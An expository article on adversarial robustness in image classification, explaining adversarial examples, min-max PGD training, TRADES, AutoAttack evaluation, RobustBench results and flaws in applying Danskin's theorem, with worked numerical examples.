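# Adversarial training and Fisher-type feature penalties: worst-case and average-case objectives for robust learning

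## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust, in the worst case and on average?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its input. The subject grew out of image recognition, where researchers reported in 2013 that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel a picture. Several families of training methods try to prevent such errors. Adversarial training fits a network to the most harmful small change that an attack can find for each training example. Sensitivity penalties, such as the penalty on Fisher information, add a term to the training objective that reduces how strongly the network's outputs or internal features respond to input changes in general. Adversarial training therefore targets the worst case while the penalties target the average, which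 affects what each method can guarantee and how to test it.

### Classifiers and standard training

A classifier takes an input x, here usually an image written as a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and picks one of several classes. A neural network computes one real number for each class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

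pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Here it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's weights to make this loss small on average over the unperturbed training examples. It does not directly constrain the network's output at points that are close to a training image but not in the data.

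The input Jacobian J describes how a network behaves at such nearby points. It is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which logit i changes as pixel j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ.

The same definition applies to any internal layer, with the layer's values in place of the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − e), where the vector e is 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Most attacks on image classifiers follow this gradient.

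To compare whole probability distributions, for instance the network's outputs before and after a perturbation, the literature mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4) it is 0.23, and with the two swapped it is 0.31. Comparing outputs this way does not require the correct label.

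### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. They found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

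*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The unit's value then changes by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the unit's value.

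Researchers make "small" precise by fixing a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed size of δ in some norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses budgets that were already common. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

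A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every value by up to eight brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of only about 2.3 steps per value, but the attacker can instead use it all to change one value by half its range.

These budgets are conventions, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that standard attacks at 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This objection is about whether the setting is realistic as a security threat, and the setting can still be useful for comparing training methods. Croce and colleagues treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Bunzel (2026) still used the same budgets to compare 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*.

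### Three training objectives

Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the data, in practice the training set. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) puts the main choices in a common notation, simplified here.

| Training method | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Standard training | E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] |
| Training on random perturbations | E[ average over δ drawn from P of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] |
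| Min-max adversarial training | E[ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] |

Here P is a stated distribution, such as uniform noise within the budget. The search for the maximum in the last row is called the inner maximisation.

All three rows begin with the same E, the average over examples. Adversarial training takes the worst perturbation of each example before averaging, so a network can reach a low adversarial loss overall and still fail badly on some images. "Average-case" and "worst-case" below therefore refer to perturbations, not to the data. Usage varies in the literature; Robey and colleagues, for example, also describe standard training as the average-case approach because it averages over the data.

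If P only produces perturbations inside the budget, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss under P, since a maximum is at least as large as an average. It is also at least as high as the clean loss, because δ = 0 is allowed. The loss under random noise can be higher or lower than the clean loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise often lowers the loss on an example. If P is Gaussian, Rice, Bair and colleagues explain in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that a worst case over it is meaningless, because the noise is unbounded and the worst draw could lie arbitrarily far from x.

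The gap between the noisy loss and the worst-case loss is large in practice. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and built adversarial versions of the training images with an average distortion of 0.058. The network misclassified all of them. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) later derived bounds that explain this pattern in classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply.

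Training on random noise does not close the gap either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, the error on attacked images was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on attacked images instead reduced it to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that zero-mean noise has, on average, a zero dot product with any particular direction, including the harmful one, so the network learns little about that direction from most noisy images. The 17.9% figure overstates the robustness gained from adversarial training, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Rice and colleagues recount how attacks with several smaller steps soon defeated networks trained this way. A stronger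 attack would only have raised the error of the noise-trained networks, so the result for noise still holds.

### Outputs and features

The choice between worst case and average case is separate from the choice of where in the network to apply the criterion, though the two are often confused. A network consists of an encoder, which maps the input to a feature vector h(x), and a final part that maps the features to logits. A criterion on the output limits how much a perturbation changes the prediction or its loss, while one on the features limits how much it changes h(x), whether or not the prediction changes. Either criterion can use the maximum or the average over perturbations, which gives four combinations.

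| | Applied to the output | Applied to the features |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Min-max adversarial training on inputs | Adversarial examples built at each layer (Szegedy and colleagues) |
| Average-case | Training on inputs with random noise | Fisher penalty on features (Pensia and colleagues) |

Noise training is the oldest entry; Robey and colleagues trace it to 1992 work by Holmström and Koistinen. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) introduced the Fisher penalty on features in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*. They treat the features as random given the input and penalise their Fisher information, which measures how fast the features' distribution changes as the input changes. The penalty belongs in the average-case row because it adds up sensitivity over all input directions instead of using only the worst one.

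The worst-case entry for features fits less well. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial perturbations of each layer's outputs and used them to train the layers above, so the perturbation is applied to the features but the loss is still measured at the output. A stricter version would search for the input change that moves h(x) furthest. They reported that training helped only when they perturbed the layers in this way, and that perturbing higher layers seemed more useful than perturbing the input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input usually worked better in networks whose hidden units have no upper limit. In those networks, the activations became very large during training, which made the added perturbation small by comparison. A fixed limit on the size of feature perturbations is therefore a weak constraint unless the scale of the features is also fixed.

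Adversarial training and the feature-level Fisher penalty are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both choices. If an experiment compares only these two methods, we can't tell whether a difference in robustness comes from replacing the maximum with an average or from moving the criterion inside the network.

### Measuring robustness

Average-case performance is easy to estimate by sampling perturbations, running the classifier and counting the errors. RobustBench does something similar for common corruptions that might occur naturally in photographs, averaging accuracy over corruption types and severities. Estimating worst-case performance requires searching for the most harmful perturbation, and the search may miss it.

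The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so evaluators run an attack instead. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget. A perturbation that changes a correct answer proves that the example is not robust, but the attack can miss such perturbations. Evaluators count a correctly classified example as robust when the attack finds none, so the reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

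A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the budget changes the prediction. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are rarely close, but the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lists one network, built for provable robustness, with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures. This robustness comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

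A run of failed defences showed how loose the upper bound can be. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, other researchers broke seven of nine non-certified defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference before the conference took place, and broke thirteen more published defences in 2020. One mundane cause of such failures is that the gradient Jᵀ(p − e) shrinks to almost nothing when the network is nearly certain of the correct class, because p is then nearly equal to e. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a defended network for which almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD had no useful gradient to follow. Dividing all the network's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work.

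Their remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
- The same method on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network.

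In RobustBench the attacks run in sequence, each only on the examples where the earlier attacks failed. Croce and Hein applied this suite to over 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a network with standard training has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network that popularised the PGD approach scores 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues), reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. The 98 models that Bunzel collected for this setting average 87.49% and 53.44%.

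AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds too. RobustBench limits the risk of overestimating robustness by excluding networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, and it records any stronger attacks people find. One entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators transferred perturbations from the network it was based on. Another entry, which adds an operator to an adversarially trained network, has the highest AutoAttack score on the list at 75.28%, and Bunzel counts it as the most robust model in this setting. An attack adapted to that operator cut the score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard now ranks the model second.

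## How does min-max adversarial training work?

Min-max adversarial training alternates between two steps: an attack perturbs a batch of training images, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form. They wrote out the min-max objective from the previous section in full, with θ for the network's weights:

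minimise over θ: E[ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

This is a saddle-point problem in which the attacker solves the inner maximisation over perturbations and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over weights. If some weights bring the whole expression close to zero, the loss is small at nearly every allowed perturbation of nearly every example, whichever attack an adversary uses. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular known attacks.

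The min-max formulation draws on robust optimisation and on the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Robust optimisation looks for the decision with the best worst-case outcome over a stated set of possibilities. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about minimising the maximum risk in the 1940s. They reinterpret the one-step attack as a crude way to solve the inner maximisation.

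### The one-step attack and the exact linear solution

The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), replaces x with

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

This is the attack on a linear unit from the previous section, with the loss gradient in place of the weights. If the loss were linear in x, it would be the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the losses at x and at the perturbed point, recomputing the perturbation as the weights changed. On MNIST, this training also reduced the error on unperturbed digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

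For a linear classifier with two classes, we can solve the inner maximisation exactly under any norm. Let the classifier compute w·x + b and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which falls as the margin grows. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). The attacker therefore wants the most negative value of y(w·δ) that the budget allows, which is −ε‖w‖\*. Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. So

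maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss = log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖\*))).

Take w = (3, −4), a margin of 2.2, a budget of 0.3 and the label +1.

| Budget | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0, 0) | 2.2 | 0.105 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.3 | 5 | (−0.18, 0.24) | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 7 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.644 |

The classifier is still right in all three cases, but only barely in the last. An ℓ∞ attack could change its answer with a budget above 2.2/7, or about 0.314, and an ℓ2 attack with a budget above 0.44. The two norms give similar results with only two inputs, but for an image with thousands of pixels, the ℓ1 norm of the weights can be far larger than the ℓ2 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

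The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, but it subtracts a multiple of ‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss instead of adding it to the loss. The term therefore fades once the margin is large. With the same weights and a margin of 10, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss only from about 0.00005 to 0.0004, while weight decay with a coefficient of 0.3 would still add 2.1. In a deeper network on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set. If a model can't reach large margins, the adversarial term does not fade and makes the underfitting worse.

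### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can land well short of the worst point. Mądry and colleagues therefore train on PGD examples, recomputing the gradient after each small step. The name comes from minimisation, and here the method descends on the negative of the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, training on one batch goes as follows:

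1. Start from a random δ, with every entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network forward and backward at x + δ to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back onto the budget by setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, and update the weights.

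Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and α is 2. If a pixel has moved by +7 and its gradient is positive, step 3 takes it to +9 and step 4 returns it to +8. If its gradient then turns negative, the next iteration moves it to +6. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

Step 6 treats δ as a fixed number and ignores that changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maximisers, though real networks satisfy neither condition. Each time an image comes up again in training, the attack starts from a new random point. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack several times per batch.

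They used seven steps of size 2 for a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, and forty steps of size 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. Ten steps of size 2 later became common on CIFAR-10. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks at DeepMind and found no significant gain from using more than ten steps. They warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking, in which the attack fails only because the gradients are misleading.

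PGD can miss the true maximum because the loss has many local peaks as a function of the input. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the perturbation budget, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. This suggests that a single run is usually about as good as many. The test covered few images, and they acknowledge that it can't rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient steps rarely reach.

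### The cost of training

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that such a step takes about as much computation as a normal weight update, so K-step PGD training takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of standard training. Seven-step training should therefore take about eight times as long. For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured 5,418 minutes for seven-step training and 780 for standard training, a factor of 6.9.

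The rule overestimates because an attack step is somewhat cheaper than a weight update. A full backward pass computes gradients for both the layer inputs and the weights, and costs about two forward passes. The attack needs only the first kind, which costs about one. Bartoldson and colleagues count in these units for a ten-step recipe with the TRADES loss, a variant of the objective described below:

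| Operation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Standard training step (forward and backward) | 3 |
| Ten attack steps, two passes each | 20 |
| Output on the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Forward passes on clean and perturbed images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass over both | 4 |
| Total for one adversarial training step | 27 |

An adversarial step therefore takes nine times as much computation as a standard one. By the same count, plain seven-step PGD training would take 17 passes, or 5.7 times as many as standard training. The measured ratio of 6.9 lies between 5.7 and the simpler estimate.

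Shafahi and colleagues reduce the computation by using the same backward pass to update the weights and compute the input gradient. They train on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and cut the number of epochs to match, which keeps total computation close to that of standard training. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network was 46.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for a network trained with seven-step PGD. The network trained with repeats had 1.3 points lower clean accuracy.

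Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to a single gradient step but started it from a random point in the budget. Combined with general techniques for fast training, such as lower numerical precision, this gave 46.1% robust accuracy in about 12 minutes. That was as good as the earlier published results for PGD training, and they describe the method as equally effective, but seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes when they applied the same fast-training techniques to it. The single-step method was also sensitive to step size, and its robust accuracy fell to zero when they raised the step from 10/255 to 16/255.

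### The original CIFAR-10 results

Mądry and colleagues trained a widened version of ResNet, a standard image network. With standard training, it classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. PGD training lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%. Unlike the broken defences of those years, the PGD-trained network later lost only a couple of points under AutoAttack.

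The size of the network mattered. A narrower version, also trained with PGD, had 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy, so the extra width helped mainly on clean images. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although standard training made them accurate. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a boundary that keeps a whole box around each training point on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the points.

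### TRADES

The saddle-point objective contains only the loss on perturbed images, so it offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting the errors a classifier makes under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong with no perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to carry them across. Neither quantity is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues replace both with smooth upper bounds. In the form most later work uses, the resulting objective, TRADES, is

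E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

where p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities at x. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ, and they allow the two distributions in the second term to swap places.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The saddle-point loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. TRADES adds a clean loss of 0.105 to β times a KL divergence of 0.226, which gives 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.46 at β = 6. Only the clean loss uses the label, so training can also apply the KL term to unlabeled images. If the clean prediction is wrong, the KL term is still smaller when the perturbed prediction matches it, and the clean loss has to correct the error.

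The attack also differs slightly because it maximises the KL divergence instead of the loss. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. PGD would never leave that point, so Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise.

They use an artificial example to show what β trades off. Points lie on a line between 0 and 1, in strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both counts. A β near zero favours the first classifier and a very large β the second. Real images are not arranged this badly, but accuracy moves in the same directions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several weights and tested it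 with 20-step PGD:

| β (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increase in β raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Increasing β from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by one more point and lowers clean accuracy by another two. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

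With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of that difference seems to come from parts of the training other than the objective. When Gowal and colleagues compared the two objectives in the same set-up, TRADES raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.91% and reduced clean accuracy from 84.85% to 82.74%. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training, stopped before it overfitted, achieved improvements similar to those of TRADES.

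### What later recipes added

Gowal and colleagues measured several other changes against the same baseline, a 28-layer WideResNet with 36 million weights. They tested robustness with a combination of strong attacks that includes parts of AutoAttack. A network five times the size, with 186 million weights, reached 52.91% robust accuracy, a gain of 2.1 points. Weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of their final values, helped about as much as TRADES. Extra data helped far more, raising robust accuracy to 58.41% and clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. For this test, they used a separate, non-robust classifier to label 500,000 images from a large web collection, then trained on these along with the original 50,000. By combining larger networks, weight averaging and a smoother activation function, they reached 57.20% robust accuracy without the extra images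 and 65.88% with them.

Synthetic images can replace outside data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. They trained the generator only on CIFAR-10's own training images. The generator's quality mattered a great deal. For one network size, training with a million images from a newer diffusion model gave 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 63.38% that earlier researchers had obtained with 100 million images from an older one. For a larger network, going from one million images to 50 million raised accuracy from 65.54% to 70.69%, although training also ran five times as long.

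Bartoldson and colleagues kept this recipe, including ten-step PGD and TRADES with β = 5, and studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. They concluded that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same computation on more images, scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

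| Training recipe | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 36 million weights | Gowal and colleagues | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| The same, with 500,000 extra images | Gowal and colleagues | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES, weight averaging, 50 million synthetic images, 267 million weights | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| A larger network, 500 million training samples | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

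More scale alone is unlikely to improve much on the last row. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs that level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and they estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their largest runs used. Part of this limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong, and by the team's criteria 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class.

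Recent work has looked for other ways to use the diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its features with the diffusion model's internal representations, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

These recipes have reduced the loss of clean accuracy but not eliminated it. In Bunzel's comparison, the CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget average 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than the same or a closely related architecture with standard training.

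## What does adversarial training guarantee, and where does it fail?

Adversarial training would come with a guarantee if an attack could always find the exact inner maximum. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class more than half of the total probability at every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can cause a misclassification. The average worst-case loss, L, also limits how many images can fail. Because cross-entropy is never negative, at most a share L / log 2 of the images can have a worst-case loss of log 2 or more. An average of 0.07 would keep the error under any attack within the budget to at most about 10%.

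In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum loss within the perturbation budget, the weight update does not always lower that maximum, and cross-entropy can rank perturbations differently from classification error. Even an exact solution on the training set would not guarantee robustness on test images, under larger budgets or in other norms.

### Low training loss is not a certificate

PGD finds one point within the perturbation budget, and the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training reduces this bound, which can approach zero while the worst-case loss stays high. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on one-step (FGSM) examples. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, compared with 90.3% of clean images and 0.0% of images perturbed by seven-step PGD.

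Networks trained with PGD leave a smaller gap. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under a single 40-step run and 89.3% under 20 restarts of 100 steps each. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for their CIFAR-10 network, since AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by less than two points more than PGD does. These results cover only known attacks, so they don't rule out a harmful perturbation of any particular image.

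### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Mądry and colleagues justify treating the perturbation as fixed during the weight update with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image with weights θ and perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over the budget. Let D(θ) be the set of all perturbations that reach this maximum. If the budget is a compact set and the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and is continuous, then the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is

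φ′(θ; h) = maximum over δ in D(θ) of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ).

When only one perturbation maximizes the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that, when there are several maximisers, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers φ, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that φ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference works for a differentiable function, but φ has a kink where maximisers tie, so it can rise in both directions.

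The smallest example comes from Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, and a step against it makes θ negative and φ larger. Zero is already the best possible θ here, so no step could have helped. With two weights, the update can fail even where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, their gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and both losses are linear in the weights. For a step size η:

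| Direction of the step | Change in first loss | Change in second loss | Change in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first gradient, (−2, −1) | −5η | +η | +η |
| Against the second gradient, (1, −1) | +η | −2η | +η |
| (0, −1) | −η | −η | −η |

Neither gradient gives a useful update at any learning rate, though a direction that lowers both losses exists. Danskin's formula shows that we can find it by stepping against the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients. Here that average is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second, or (0, 1).

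It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In Cevher's measurements, attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had also observed. Similar losses are not exact ties, and with a single maximiser the theorem guarantees descent for a small enough step. However, when another perturbation is only slightly less harmful, that step may have to be far smaller than a normal learning rate. Latorre and colleagues built a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) on the corrected reading of the theorem. They report that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training and that training was more stable. They also report that PGD still works better on networks with the usual components (ReLU units and batch normalisation), a result that current theory can't explain.

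A later test of DDi on text gave a worse result. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that film-review classifiers had 17.82% accuracy under a word-substitution attack after standard training and 56.54% after DDi training. But the DDi classifier was so overconfident that its outputs gave the attack's search little guidance. When the attacks were built with its logits rescaled and then applied to the unmodified classifier, its accuracy fell to 18.36%. Accuracy after a form of PGD training fell from 58.02% to 17.73% in the same test, so the weakness is not specific to DDi.

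Real training also violates the theorem's other conditions. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the version of the theorem for such losses still requires at least one true maximiser. PGD typically reaches only local maxima. At a point that is not a true maximiser, the gradient can be zero, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argue that each local maximum is a true maximum over some smaller region, so the update makes progress against attacks confined to that region. This is a reasonable explanation of why training helps, but it does not guarantee robustness to perturbations elsewhere in the budget.

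### Maximising cross-entropy is not the same as finding errors

Classification error is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient, and both the attack and the weight update use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this suits the weight update but not the attack. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it in the weight update also limits the error, but an attack can increase it without causing an error.

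In an example with three classes, class 1 is correct and two perturbations are within the budget. The margin is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, which equals the log of the ratio of that wrong class's probability to the correct class's.

| Perturbation | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) | 1.02 | −0.12 | Correct |
| B | (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.80 | +0.20 | Wrong |

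An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns A and misses the error at B, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the rest is divided. With K classes, the correct class can win with a probability just above 1/K, so a prediction can be correct at a loss of almost log K, while an error is possible at any loss above log 2. For ten classes, a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 may therefore be correct or wrong. For a thousand classes, the range extends to 6.91.

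Robey and colleagues show that a real classifier can behave like this. Their classifier maps two inputs to the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the point (0, −1), the first class is correct, and perturbations can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.8. The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy, 0.97, but the logits are (0.2, 0, 0), so the prediction is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives a slightly lower loss, 0.92, but the logits become (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class.

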